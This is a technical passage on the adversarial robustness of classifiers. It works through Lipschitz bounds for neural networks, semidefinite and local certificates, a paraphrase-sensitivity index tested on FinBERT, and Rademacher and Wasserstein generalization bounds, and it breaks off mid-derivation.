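The average distance to the boundary is a poor guide to how many inputs an attacker can flip with a small budget. If the average is 2.02, at most $2.02/3 \approx 67\%$ of inputs can be 3 or more away from the boundary, so an attacker with a 2-norm budget of 3 can flip at least 33%, while the true figure is 84%. For a budget of 1, this reasoning gives no information, although the attacker can flip about 16% of the inputs.

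Quadratic classifiers of the form $x^\top A x$ are wrong half the time on this data, because they assign the same label to $x$ and $-x$ and the two classes are mirror images of each other. A theorem of Dobriban and colleagues shows that no classifier can improve on the equal-weight rule for 2-norm budgets below 2. A more flexible classifier helps on the line images because their classes differ in a robust feature that no linear rule can use, whereas these two Gaussian classes differ only in their means.

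## How far can a small input change move a feedforward network's output?

For a linear classifier, a simple formula based on the weights gives exactly how far an attacker can lower the margin. A feedforward network has no such formula, because its activations pass on some changes and block others, depending on the input. We can still follow a change through the layers and bound how much it grows in each one.

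### Following a change through the layers

Write a network with $L$ layers as

$$h_0 = x, \qquad h_k = \sigma(W_k h_{k-1} + b_k)\ \text{ for } k = 1, \dots, L-1, \qquad f(x) = W_L h_{L-1} + b_L,$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation. Compare the outputs for $x$ and $x + \delta$, where $\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon$. In the first layer, the constant $b_1$ cancels, so the two results differ by $W_1\delta$ before the activation. By the definition of the spectral norm, this difference is at most $\|W_1\|_2\,\varepsilon$ long. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so applying it to each entry can't lengthen the difference. The second layer then stretches it by at most $\|W_2\|_2$, and so on up to the last layer:

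$$\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_2 \;\le\; P\,\varepsilon, \qquad P = \|W_L\|_2 \cdots \|W_2\|_2\,\|W_1\|_2.$$

$P$ is the product bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. If the activation's Lipschitz constant is not 1, the product also includes that constant once for each hidden layer (every layer except the last). For example, if three layers have spectral norms of 2, 3 and 1.5 and the activation is ReLU, an input change of length 0.1 can grow to at most 0.2 after the first layer, 0.6 after the second and 0.9 after the third.

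Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues derived this bound in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and computed the spectral norm of each of the eight weight layers in AlexNet, an image classifier. Five of these layers are convolutional, so they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. A convolution is a linear map, so it also has a spectral norm. The eight norms lie between 2.75 and 11, and their product is about 790,000. AlexNet's normalisation layers can increase the bound further.

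Tsuzuku and colleagues extended the method to other network designs. If a network adds the outputs of two branches, their Lipschitz constants add up, and if it places the outputs side by side, the combined constant is $\sqrt{L_1^2 + L_2^2}$. Max-pooling, which replaces each small window of values with its maximum, can lengthen a change when windows overlap, because a value that lies in $n$ windows may be the maximum in all of them. Szegedy and colleagues had assumed that it never does, and Tsuzuku and colleagues corrected this with a safe factor of $\sqrt n$.

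The product bound takes little computation. Repeatedly multiplying a vector by a layer's matrix and its transpose estimates the matrix's spectral norm. Tsuzuku and colleagues found that doing this during training takes about as much computation as adding one example to each batch.

### From a Lipschitz constant to a certificate

The margin guarantee described earlier needs a Lipschitz constant for each difference between two scores, whereas the product bound $P$ covers the whole vector of scores. For a bound of this kind, Tsuzuku and colleagues proved that no change within the budget $\varepsilon$ can flip the decision if

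$$\text{margin} > \sqrt2\,P\,\varepsilon.$$

To see where the $\sqrt2$ comes from, take the correct class and any one rival, and let the attack change their scores by $a$ and $b$. These are two entries of the output change, so $a^2 + b^2 \le (P\varepsilon)^2$. The gap between the two scores changes by $a - b$, and

$$(a-b)^2 = 2(a^2+b^2) - (a+b)^2 \le 2(a^2+b^2) \le 2(P\varepsilon)^2.$$

The gap therefore shrinks by at most $\sqrt2\,P\varepsilon$. This holds for every rival, so a larger margin keeps the correct class in front.

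The worst case is $a = -b$, when the correct score falls by as much as the rival's rises. The scores $\big(x/\sqrt2,\,-x/\sqrt2\big)$ are an example. They have a Lipschitz constant of 1 and, for positive $x$, a margin of $\sqrt2\,x$. The decision flips at a distance of $x$, which is the margin divided by $\sqrt2$. Dividing by anything smaller than $\sqrt2$ would therefore be unsafe if we know only the Lipschitz constant of the whole output.

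The last layer's weights often allow a better certificate. Let $P_{\text{sub}}$ bound the Lipschitz constant of everything before the last layer, and let $w_y$ and $w_j$ be the last-layer weights for the correct class $y$ and a rival class $j$. A second condition from Tsuzuku and colleagues requires $y$ to lead each rival $j$ by at least $P_{\text{sub}}\,\|w_y - w_j\|_2\,\varepsilon$. Weights that both classes share cancel, as in a linear classifier. With the earlier weights $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$, the first condition requires a lead of about $20\,P_{\text{sub}}\,\varepsilon$, and the second only $2\,P_{\text{sub}}\,\varepsilon$.

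With AlexNet's product of 790,000, the first condition would require a margin of over a million to guarantee that no input change of length 1 flips the classification. Szegedy and colleagues stress that such a large bound doesn't show that adversarial examples exist. The product bound, like the weight norm of a linear classifier, is informative only relative to the margin.

### Why the product is loose

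A network with one input, two hidden ReLU units and one output can compute the absolute value:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x) + \mathrm{relu}(-x) = |x|.$$

The network's first weight matrix is the column $(1, -1)$ and its second is the row $(1, 1)$. Both have a spectral norm of $\sqrt2$, so the product bound is 2, but the true Lipschitz constant is 1. Only the first unit is active for positive $x$, and only the second for negative $x$, so a small change reaches the output through one unit at a time. The product bound is larger because it allows for both units to change the output in the same direction, each by the full size of the input change.

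The product bound's overestimate multiplies with depth. Feeding $|x|$ into another copy of the same network gives $|x|$ again. A chain of ten copies has ten hidden layers and a product bound of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, but its Lipschitz constant is still 1.

The product bound can be loose even if every unit is active, because successive layers may stretch different directions. If the first layer doubles only the first coordinate and the second layer doubles only the second, no input change grows by more than a factor of 2, but the product bound is 4.

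We can't safely avoid this second problem by multiplying the matrices first and then taking the norm of the product, because that norm can be too small to be an upper bound. In the absolute-value network, the product of the two matrices is $1 - 1 = 0$, which would wrongly imply that the output never changes. Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks*, prove that adding ReLUs to a linear network can increase its Lipschitz constant by any factor. ReLU never lengthens a change, but it can remove one of two contributions that would otherwise cancel.

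The bound can be very loose for a trained network. Tsuzuku and colleagues found that their bound for a small image classifier was 39.9 times the steepest gradient they could find. The true Lipschitz constant may be larger than that gradient, so the bound may exceed it by a somewhat smaller factor. The median length of the input change they could certify as harmless was 0.012, while the median length an attack needed was 0.97. When they trained a network of the same design to have a small bound relative to its margins, the bound was only 1.42 times the steepest gradient they found.

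### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

Between the points where some unit switches on or off, a ReLU network is linear. Its gradient there is

$$\nabla f(x)^\top = W_L\,D_{L-1}(x)\,W_{L-1} \cdots D_1(x)\,W_1$$

for a single output, where each $D_k(x)$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. The Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest gradient. Finding it means searching over the patterns of active units, and 100 hidden units have $2^{100}$ conceivable patterns, or more than $10^{30}$.

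Many of these patterns never occur, and working out which ones do is part of the difficulty. Geuchen and colleagues give an example with two inputs and three hidden units:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = -\mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{relu}(x_2 - x_1) + \mathrm{relu}(2x_1 - x_2).$$

The network's true Lipschitz constant is $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. On the line $x_1 = x_2$, the first two units are both inactive, and for positive inputs the gradient formula gives a vector of length $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$. But this pattern occurs only on that line, where the network has a kink and the formula doesn't give a real gradient. An upper bound that includes every pattern is therefore too high, though still well below the product bound of about 5.13.

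Xue, Lindemann and colleagues note in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can compute it for every network in time polynomial in the network's size. Practical methods therefore compute an upper bound that is tighter than the product.

### Semidefinite programs

The best-known of these methods is LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. It uses a fact about activations that the product bound ignores. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states the condition in general form: the slope between any two points on the activation's graph must lie in a known interval $[\alpha, \beta]$. For ReLU the interval is $[0, 1]$. If a unit's input changes by $z_i$,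 its output thus changes by some $h_i$ between 0 and $z_i$, and so

$$h_i(z_i - h_i) \ge 0.$$

The product bound uses only the size of $h_i$, but this inequality also fixes its sign.

For a network with one hidden layer, LipSDP looks for the smallest $\gamma$ for which some non-negative numbers $\lambda_i$ satisfy

$$\gamma\,\|\Delta x\|_2^2 - \|\Delta y\|_2^2 \;\ge\; 2\sum_i \lambda_i\,h_i(z_i - h_i)$$

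for every input change $\Delta x$ and all values of $h_i$, where $\Delta y$ is the resulting output change. The right-hand side is never negative for a real network, so $\|\Delta y\|_2 \le \sqrt\gamma\,\|\Delta x\|_2$, and $\sqrt\gamma$ is a valid bound on the Lipschitz constant. Both sides are quadratic in the changes, which turns the condition into a requirement that a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Minimising $\gamma$ under such a requirement is a semidefinite program, a type of problem that standard software can solve in polynomial time.

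We can check the absolute-value network by hand. An input change of $\delta$ gives $z_1 = \delta$ and $z_2 = -\delta$. With $\gamma = \lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$, the left-hand side minus the right-hand side is

$$\delta^2 - (h_1+h_2)^2 - 2h_1(\delta - h_1) - 2h_2(-\delta - h_2) = (\delta - h_1 + h_2)^2,$$

which is never negative. The bound is therefore 1, the exact constant, where the product gave 2.

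LipSDP doesn't always improve on the product bound. The network $\mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(-x)$ outputs $x$, so its constant is 1, but its product bound is again 2. The slope condition treats each unit separately and allows $h_1 = \delta$ together with $h_2 = -\delta$, which would move the output by $2\delta$. LipSDP's bound stays at 2 because the condition doesn't include the fact that the two units are never active together.

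*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP as the least conservative method with polynomial-time guarantees, but one that scales much less well than the product bound. The matrix in LipSDP's condition has a row for every input, hidden unit and output. For a network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units and 10 outputs, the product bound needs only three spectral norms, while LipSDP needs a matrix with 2,794 rows and a separate $\lambda_i$ for each of the 2,000 hidden units.

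Two kinds of shortcut reduce the computation. Each layer interacts only with its neighbours, so most of the matrix is zero. Xue and colleagues use this to replace the one large condition with an equivalent set of smaller ones, so the bound loses no accuracy, and the time saved grows with depth. The other approach cuts the network into shorter subnetworks and combines their bounds, but each cut brings back some of the looseness of the product bound. *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* (2024) found no existing way of speeding up the calculation that works well for networks that are both deep and wide.

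### Bounds that hold only near one input

A Lipschitz constant covers all pairs of inputs, but an attacker has to stay within $\varepsilon$ of one particular input. Consider a two-class classifier that outputs A when its score is positive:

$$s(x) = 1 - \mathrm{relu}\big(100\,(x - 0.1)\big).$$

At $x = 0$ the score is 1, and it reaches zero at $x = 0.11$. The Lipschitz constant is 100, so the global certificate covers only changes up to 0.01. There is no factor of $\sqrt2$ because the classifier has a single score. But the hidden unit is inactive everywhere within 0.1 of the input, so the score is constant there, and a local certificate can cover changes up to 0.1, close to the true distance of 0.11.

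A first-layer unit can't switch between active and inactive if its value before the activation is further from zero than $\varepsilon$ times the length of its weight vector. Units that stay inactive can be left out of the calculation, and units that stay active behave linearly, so only the remaining units need a worst-case treatment. Later layers require bounds on how far their inputs can move, and these bounds get looser with every layer. Methods such as LiPopt, which uses linear programs, compute local bounds of this kind. The calculation has to be repeated for each input, whereas a global constant is computed once for the whole network.

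How much local estimates help depends on the network. In the ordinary image classifier of Tsuzuku and colleagues, the steepest gradient found anywhere was only 1.13 times the steepest found near a typical input. An exact global constant would have removed nearly all the looseness, most of which came from the product bound. Even with the local estimates, the smallest change that the attack found was about 1.8 times the certified distance. The attack may have missed smaller changes, which would explain part of this gap.

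### Lipschitz constants of random networks

Mathematicians have worked out how large the true constant is for networks with random weights, which are the usual starting point of training. The results below concern ReLU networks with $d$ inputs, a single output and $H$ hidden layers of $N$ units each. The hidden layers have independent Gaussian weights with variance $2/N$, and the output layer has Gaussian weights with variance 1.

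Geuchen and colleagues proved that for one hidden layer of any width, the constant lies between $\sqrt d/(4\sqrt2)$ and a fixed multiple of $\sqrt d$ with high probability. For deeper networks they had a lower bound of $\sqrt d/4$, but their upper bound contained the factor $(3\sqrt2)^H$, which is about 1.9 million for ten hidden layers. They couldn't tell whether depth had such an effect.

It doesn't, at least in wide networks. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, proved matching upper and lower bounds for networks without added constants (the $b_k$). If the width is at least of order $dH^6\ln(eH)$, then with high probability

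$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\asymp\; \sqrt{d\,\ln(eH)},$$

where $\asymp$ means equal up to a fixed constant factor. The exponential factor was a product of the earlier proof. Depth does have a real effect, but a very small one: going from one hidden layer to 100 multiplies the expression by about 2.4.

The product bound grows much faster with depth on the same networks. A wide hidden layer has a spectral norm of about $2\sqrt2$, so the bound is close to $\sqrt2\,(2\sqrt2)^{H-1}\sqrt N$. With ten hidden layers this is about $16{,}000\,\sqrt N$, while $\sqrt{d\ln(eH)}$ is about $1.8\,\sqrt d$. The product bound is so large because each layer stretches a few directions by $2\sqrt2$ but hardly changes the length of a typical vector. Multiplying by the weights doubles the squared length on average, and ReLU then halves it by switching off about half of the units. The product bound would be accurate only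 if a change left every layer in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most.

Added constants make the analysis harder. If they come from a fixed symmetric distribution such as a Gaussian, the lower bound remains $\sqrt{d\,\ln(eH)}$, but the best upper bound of Dirksen and colleagues is of order $\sqrt d\,(\sqrt H + \sqrt{\ln N})$. The true growth with depth lies between the two. The $\sqrt H$ comes from a part of the proof that handles inputs close to zero, where the added constants can outweigh the signal.

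For a 2-norm budget, local bounds would not be much tighter than a global bound in these random networks. The gradient at any fixed non-zero input already has length of order $\sqrt d$, and the gradient at the worst input is longer by a factor of at most about $\sqrt{\ln(eH)}$. This agrees with the small difference between global and local estimates in the trained classifier of Tsuzuku and colleagues. For a 1-norm budget, the attacker's effect depends on the largest entry of the gradient. This entry is only of order $\sqrt{\ln d}$ at a fixed input but reaches order $\sqrt{d\,\ln(eH)}$ at some inputs. When $d = 10{,}000$, $\sqrt{\ln d}$ is about 3 and $\sqrt d$ is 100, so a global constant would greatly overstate the network's sensitivity for most inputs.

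These theorems don't cover trained networks, because training changes the weights. They do show that the product bound can be much larger than the true constant, even in a network not trained to be robust.

### An eigenvalue index for text classifiers

An attacker usually rewrites a text without changing its meaning, because words can't be shifted slightly as pixel values can. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) measures such changes with two models. The target model turns a text $x$ into a vector $e_M(x)$ and classifies it by the sign of a linear score $w \cdot e_M(x) + b$, with $\|w\|_2 = 1$. A second model, the proxy, turns the text into another vector, and a paraphrase is within the budget $\eta$ if it moves the proxy's vector by at most $\eta$. The attacker looks for paraphrases that move the target's vector far while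 keeping the proxy's vector close to the original.

To use calculus, the two researchers describe small changes of wording by a vector $u$ of continuous coordinates. Let $J_M$ and $J_P$ be the matrices of first derivatives of the target's and the proxy's vectors with respect to $u$, and let $A = J_M^\top J_M$ and $B = J_P^\top J_P$. To first order, a change $u$ moves the target's vector by a squared distance of $u^\top A u$ and the proxy's by $u^\top B u$. The attackability index is the largest ratio of the two:

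$$\lambda^*(x) = \max_{u \ne 0}\frac{u^\top A u}{u^\top B u}.$$

The index $\lambda^*$ equals the largest eigenvalue of $B^{-1/2}AB^{-1/2}$, and an input change within a budget of $\eta$ can move the target's vector by at most $\eta\sqrt{\lambda^*}$. So $\sqrt{\lambda^*}$ acts as a spectral norm, with the proxy measuring the length of the input change.

Only movement along $w$ can change the answer. The largest possible movement in that direction is $\eta\sqrt{\Sigma_w}$, where $\Sigma_w = w^\top J_M B^{-1} J_M^\top w$, so in the first-order model a flip is possible exactly when

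$$\eta\,\sqrt{\Sigma_w(x)} > |w \cdot e_M(x) + b|.$$

Since $\Sigma_w$ never exceeds $\lambda^*$, using the index $\lambda^*$ in its place makes the same test more conservative. For example, if $J_M = \mathrm{diag}(3, 1)$ and $J_P = \mathrm{diag}(1, 2)$, the coordinate ratios are 9 and 1/4, so $\lambda^* = 9$. If $w$ points along the second coordinate and the score is 1, a flip requires a budget above 2, but the test based on $\lambda^*$ rules out flips only up to a budget of 1/3.

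Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tried this on FinBERT, a language model that labels financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral. Its last layer is linear. To handle three classes, they took $w$ to be the difference between the weights of the correct class and those of the closest competing class. They used 190 sentences that FinBERT classified correctly, 185 of which had usable paraphrases, typically about 35 each.

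The smallest budget that satisfies the flip condition is the absolute score divided by $\sqrt{\Sigma_w}$. This predicted budget ranked the sentences fairly well. When we compare a sentence that at least one paraphrase within the median budget flipped with a sentence that none did, the predicted budget is lower for the flipped sentence about 91% of the time. Among sentences that flipped, the rank correlation between the predicted budget and the budget actually needed was 0.58.

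The index itself was much less precise. When the coordinates came from real paraphrases, $\lambda^*$ was typically about 30 times larger than $\Sigma_w$. Both are squared distances, so $\lambda^*$ overstated the attacker's reach by a factor of about 5.4. As a result, the upper bound on the share of flippable sentences based on $\lambda^*$ reached 100% at very small budgets. A sharper bound based on $\Sigma_w$ reached 100% at a budget of about 0.2. The closest paraphrases were about 0.25 away, so neither bound was informative at distances where there was a paraphrase to test.

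At large budgets, the flip condition also predicted that about 97% of the sentences could be flipped, but trying all the available paraphrases flipped only about 39%. The share rose from 11% with four paraphrases per sentence to 31% with 25, so trying more paraphrases would probably have flipped more sentences. For every sentence that flipped, the first-order model underestimated the budget needed.

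That pessimism is not something to rely on, because a first-order condition uses only the slope at the original input. In the earlier example $s(x) = 1 - \mathrm{relu}(100(x - 0.1))$, the slope at $x = 0$ is zero, so a first-order test would declare the input safe for any budget, although a change of just over 0.11 flips it. To turn the flip condition into a guarantee for the continuous model, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari subtract a limit $r(\eta)$ on the error of the linear approximation, and the text is safe only if

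$$\eta\,\sqrt{\Sigma_w(x)} < |w \cdot e_M(x) + b| - r(\eta).$$

This error is of order $\eta^2/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $B$. It becomes large if the proxy is barely sensitive to some change of wording, because the attacker can then move far in that direction within the budget. Computing $r(\eta)$ requires bounding the target model's second derivatives throughout the region, which is another worst-case calculation over a whole network. In the FinBERT experiments, the linear prediction was close to the model's actual response only up to a budget of about 0.03, roughly an eighth of the distance to the nearest paraphrases.

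## How is a bound on training examples extended to unseen inputs?

Dual norms and Lipschitz constants limit how much an attacker can change a classifier's output on a known input, so they can bound the adversarial risk on a training sample. The risk on new inputs can be much higher. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) cites an adversarially trained network that, under attack, correctly classified about 96% of its CIFAR-10 training images but only 47% of the test images. Later training methods narrowed this gap, though *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) still puts it at about 20 percentage points.

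### Why the standard argument needs a change

If someone chooses a classifier before drawing the sample, its average loss on the sample is a good estimate of its expected loss. For a loss between 0 and 1 and 60,000 examples, the two differ by less than 0.006 with 95% probability. This argument doesn't apply to a trained classifier, because training uses the sample to pick a classifier that does well on it. Learning theory therefore bounds the gap for every classifier in a class at once, including the one training picks.

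The usual theorems also assume that all inputs come from one fixed distribution, but the distribution of attacked inputs depends on the classifier. In the earlier 100-dimensional example, the attacker lowers every coordinate of a class A input because every weight is positive. If some weights were negative, the attacker would raise the corresponding coordinates instead.

One way to handle the change in distribution that an attack causes is to bound the risk over all the distributions the attack could produce. Another is to keep the original examples and define the loss on each one as the worst loss that an attack within the budget could cause. This loss is a function of the original example, and the original examples come from a fixed distribution. Both approaches need a measure of how flexible a class of functions is.

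### Rademacher complexity and covering numbers

Give each of $n$ training examples $z_i$ a random sign $\sigma_i$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The Rademacher complexity of a class $\mathcal H$ on this sample is

$$\mathfrak R(\mathcal H) = \mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h \in \mathcal H}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\,h(z_i)\Big].$$

The Rademacher complexity of a class of functions is large if, for most patterns of plus and minus signs assigned to the training examples, some function in the class is high on the examples with a plus and low on those with a minus. Such a class can fit noise, so a good fit to the training examples is weak evidence of a good fit to new inputs.

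For the functions $h_w(x) = wx$ with $w$ between $-1$ and 1, and 100 examples with $x = 1$ or $x = -1$, the best $w$ is 1 if $\sum_i \sigma_i x_i$ is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. The complexity is therefore the average absolute value of a sum of 100 random signs, which is about 8, divided by 100, or about 0.08. For $n$ examples, it is about $0.8/\sqrt n$.

Yin and colleagues apply the standard theorem to worst-case losses. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ every classifier $f$ in the class satisfies

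$$R_\varepsilon(f) \le \widehat R_\varepsilon(f) + 2\,\mathfrak R(\mathcal L_\varepsilon) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\mathcal L_\varepsilon$ contains the worst-case loss of each classifier as a function of the original example. $\mathfrak R(\mathcal L_\varepsilon)$ is the adversarial Rademacher complexity. The theorem holds with or without an attacker, but the maximum inside each loss makes the complexity harder to calculate.

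The covering number $N(u)$ measures the flexibility of a class of functions. It is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class lies within $u$ of one of them at every input. For the one-parameter class and inputs between $-1$ and 1, the ten functions with $w = -0.9, -0.7, \dots, 0.9$ suffice for $u = 0.1$. With $k$ parameters, the covering number grows roughly like $(1/u)^k$, so its logarithm is roughly proportional to $k$.

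Dudley's integral turns covering numbers into a bound on the complexity:

$$\mathfrak R(\mathcal H) \le \frac{12}{\sqrt n}\int_0^\infty \sqrt{\ln N(u)}\;du.$$

For the one-parameter class, the integral is about 1.07, so the bound is about $12.8/\sqrt n$, 16 times the true value. Researchers still use the integral, for example in *Adversarial generalization of unfolding (model-based) networks* (2025), because counting the functions in a complicated class is often easier than working out how well they fit random signs.

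### The transport method

*Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (Tu, Zhang and Tao, 2018) allows the distribution to shift and bounds the risk over all the distributions that could result. Yang and colleagues later built their multi-label bounds on this method.

For a classifier $f$, let $T_f$ map each example $(x, y)$ to $(x^*, y)$, where $x^*$ is the worst input within the budget. Applying $T_f$ to the data distribution $D$ gives a moved distribution $D_f$. The ordinary risk of $f$ on $D_f$ equals its adversarial risk on $D$. The 100-dimensional example used this idea when a budget of 0.1 moved the class means from $\pm 0.2$ to $\pm 0.1$.

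The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. No example moves further than $\varepsilon$, so $D_f$ lies within Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$ of $D$ for every classifier $f$. The adversarial risk of $f$ is therefore at most its worst ordinary risk over all distributions in the Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $D$, and this ball does not depend on $f$.

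This step can make the bound much looser, because the ball limits only the average distance that inputs move. Suppose a classifier gets every input right, every input lies at a distance of 1 from the decision boundary, and the budget is 0.1. No attack can change any of the classifications, so the adversarial risk is zero. But the ball also allows a tenth of the inputs to move by 1 while the rest stay in place, since the average move is still 0.1, and this produces a risk of 10%. Tu and colleagues also count a change of label as a move of length 1, so their ball includes distributions in which a tenth of the labels are wrong. An attacker who changes only inputs can't produce those distributions.

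This looseness comes from the choice of ball, not from moving the distribution, and a different ball would avoid it. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) relates attacks on individual inputs to the $\infty$-Wasserstein distance, which measures the longest move instead of the average one, and notes that the worst case over the average-move ball is at least as large as over the $\infty$-Wasserstein ball. *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk Under Misspecified Models* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) proves that if the loss and the classifier are continuous, the adversarial risk equals the worst case when the $\infty$-Wasserstein limit applies to each label separately.

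The advantage of the average-move ball is a duality theorem, which Tu and colleagues take from Gao and Kleywegt. It replaces the search over distributions with a search over a single number $\lambda$:

$$\max_{Q \text{ in the ball}} \mathbb E_Q[\ell_f(z)] = \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon + \mathbb E_D\big[\varphi_{\lambda,f}(z)\big]\Big\}, \qquad \varphi_{\lambda,f}(z) = \sup_{z'}\big\{\ell_f(z') - \lambda\,d(z, z')\big\}.$$

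Here $\ell_f(z)$ is the loss of $f$ on the example $z = (x, y)$, and $d$ is the distance between examples. The attacker may move an example anywhere, but incurs a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of distance. If every input lies 1 from the boundary, flipping its classification raises the loss by 1 and incurs a penalty of $\lambda$, so $\varphi$ is $\max(0, 1 - \lambda)$. The sum $0.1\lambda + \max(0, 1 - \lambda)$ is smallest at $\lambda = 1$, where it is 0.1, the same 10% as before.

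Let $\lambda_f$ be the smallest penalty per unit of distance at which moving a training example never raises its loss by more than the penalty. At $\lambda_f$, $\varphi$ equals the ordinary loss on the training sample, so the worst case over the ball around the sample is at most $\widehat R_0(f) + \lambda_f\,\varepsilon$. Since $\lambda_f$ never exceeds the Lipschitz constant of the loss, the attack again adds at most a constant times the budget to the bound.

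The last step adds the sampling error. Tu and colleagues take the best price for the sample and use it for the true distribution too. The error is then at most the gap between the sample average and the expectation of a single function $\varphi_{\lambda,f}$. To cover all these functions, one covers the ordinary losses and also an interval of prices, so the attacker adds only one parameter to the class. With Dudley's integral, this gives

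$$R_\varepsilon(f) \le \widehat R_0(f) + \lambda_f\,\varepsilon + \frac{24J}{\sqrt n} + \frac{12\sqrt\pi}{\sqrt n}\,\Delta\,\mathrm{diam} + M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

$J$ is the integral of $\sqrt{\ln N(u/2)}$ for the ordinary losses, $\Delta$ is the length of the price interval, $\mathrm{diam}$ is the largest distance between two examples, and $M$ is the largest possible loss.

Since $\Delta$ is at most $M/\varepsilon$, the term containing it shrinks when the attack budget $\varepsilon$ is very large. Tu and colleagues suggest that a strong attacker makes different classifiers perform alike, which leaves less to overfit. They also say that the term vanishes as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, but this seems to hold only for one classifier at a time, because the interval has to cover the Lagrange multipliers of every classifier in the class.

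### The bounds for support vector machines and networks

For a support vector machine with hinge loss, let the weights have a 2-norm of at most $B$ and the inputs a length of at most $r$ in $d$ dimensions. The bound becomes

$$R_\varepsilon(f) \le \widehat R_0(f) + \lambda_f\,\varepsilon + \frac{144\,B\,r\sqrt d}{\sqrt n} + \frac{12\sqrt\pi\,(2r+1)\,\Delta}{\sqrt n} + (1 + Br)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

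The value of $\lambda_f$ is at most the larger of $\|w\|_2$ and twice the largest margin in the sample. The margin appears in this bound only because the ball allows labels to change. The factor $\sqrt d$ comes from covering the possible weight vectors, which fill a ball in $d$ dimensions. The largest distance between two examples is $2r + 1$, and the largest hinge loss is $1 + Br$. With $B = r = 1$, 784 input dimensions and 60,000 examples, the third term is 16.5, although the loss can't exceed 2.

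The network bound uses the ramp loss, which is 1 for a negative margin, 0 for a margin above $\gamma$, and falls in a straight line between them. Let layer $i$ have a spectral norm of at most $s_i$, a Frobenius norm of at most $F_i$, and an activation with Lipschitz constant $\rho_i$. Let $m$ be the width, counting the input as a layer. Then

$$R_\varepsilon(f) \le \widehat R_0(f) + \lambda_f\,\varepsilon + \frac{288\,r\,m}{\gamma\sqrt n}\,\prod_{i=1}^L \rho_i s_i\,\Big(\sum_{i=1}^L \sqrt{F_i/s_i}\Big)^2 + \frac{12\sqrt\pi\,(2r+1)\,\Delta}{\sqrt n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

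The coefficient $\lambda_f$ is at most $2/\gamma$ times the product bound, unless a term for label changes is larger. So the product of spectral norms multiplies both the part of the bound due to the attacker and the large sampling term.

Consider three layers with a spectral norm of 1 and a Frobenius norm of 5 each, a width of 784, inputs of length at most 1, ReLU activations and $\gamma = 1$. With 60,000 examples, the factors of the third term are:

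| Factor | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 288 | Dudley's integral, the margin and the covering of balls |
| Input length $r$ | 1 | A change in the weights has more effect on longer inputs |
| Width $m$ | 784 | Every entry of a weight matrix counts as a free parameter |
| Product of the $\rho_i s_i$ | 1 | Later layers can amplify a change in the weights of earlier ones |
| $\big(\sum\sqrt{F_i/s_i}\big)^2$ | $(3\sqrt5)^2 = 45$ | The proof divides the permitted error among the layers |
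| $\gamma\sqrt n$ | 245 (divides) | Margin and sample size |

The term comes to $288 \times 784 \times 45 / 245 \approx 41{,}500$, although the loss can't exceed 1. Reducing the term to 1 would take about $10^{14}$ examples. The example also favors the bound, because its product of spectral norms is 1, compared with about 790,000 for AlexNet.

This term doesn't contain $\varepsilon$, so it would be just as large without an attacker. Most of the looseness comes from the covering argument. It treats each $784 \times 784$ weight matrix as a point in a space of 614,656 dimensions and measures errors in the Frobenius norm, although the effect on the output depends only on the spectral norm. It also doesn't use the limit on the spectral norm when counting the matrices. Even without the factor of 784, the term would be about 53. Part of the rest comes from replacing an integral of about 0.47 with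 1 in the proof, which more than doubles the result.

In this example, moving to the Wasserstein ball adds much less to the bound, but still too much for a loss of at most 1. Both $\lambda_f$ and $\Delta$ are below 3, so with a budget of 0.1 the attacker's part is below 0.3 and the term with $\Delta$ is below 0.8. Tu and colleagues say their bound may be loose because of both the ball and the covering numbers. They suspect that using Rademacher complexity directly would remove the dependence on dimension.

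### Making the attack part of a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, adversarial Rademacher complexity can be bounded directly in a short calculation because the worst margin has an exact formula, $y(w \cdot x + b) - \varepsilon\|w\|_*$. *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation* (Khim and Loh, 2018) treats this worst margin as the margin of a new classifier on the unattacked data. A network's worst margin has no such formula, so its adversarial Rademacher complexity is much harder to bound.

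The attack lowers the margin of every example by the same amount, $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. Leaving out the intercept $b$, the complexity of the attacked margins is

$$\frac1n\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_w\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\,y_i\,w \cdot x_i \;-\; \varepsilon\|w\|_*\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\Big\}\Big].$$

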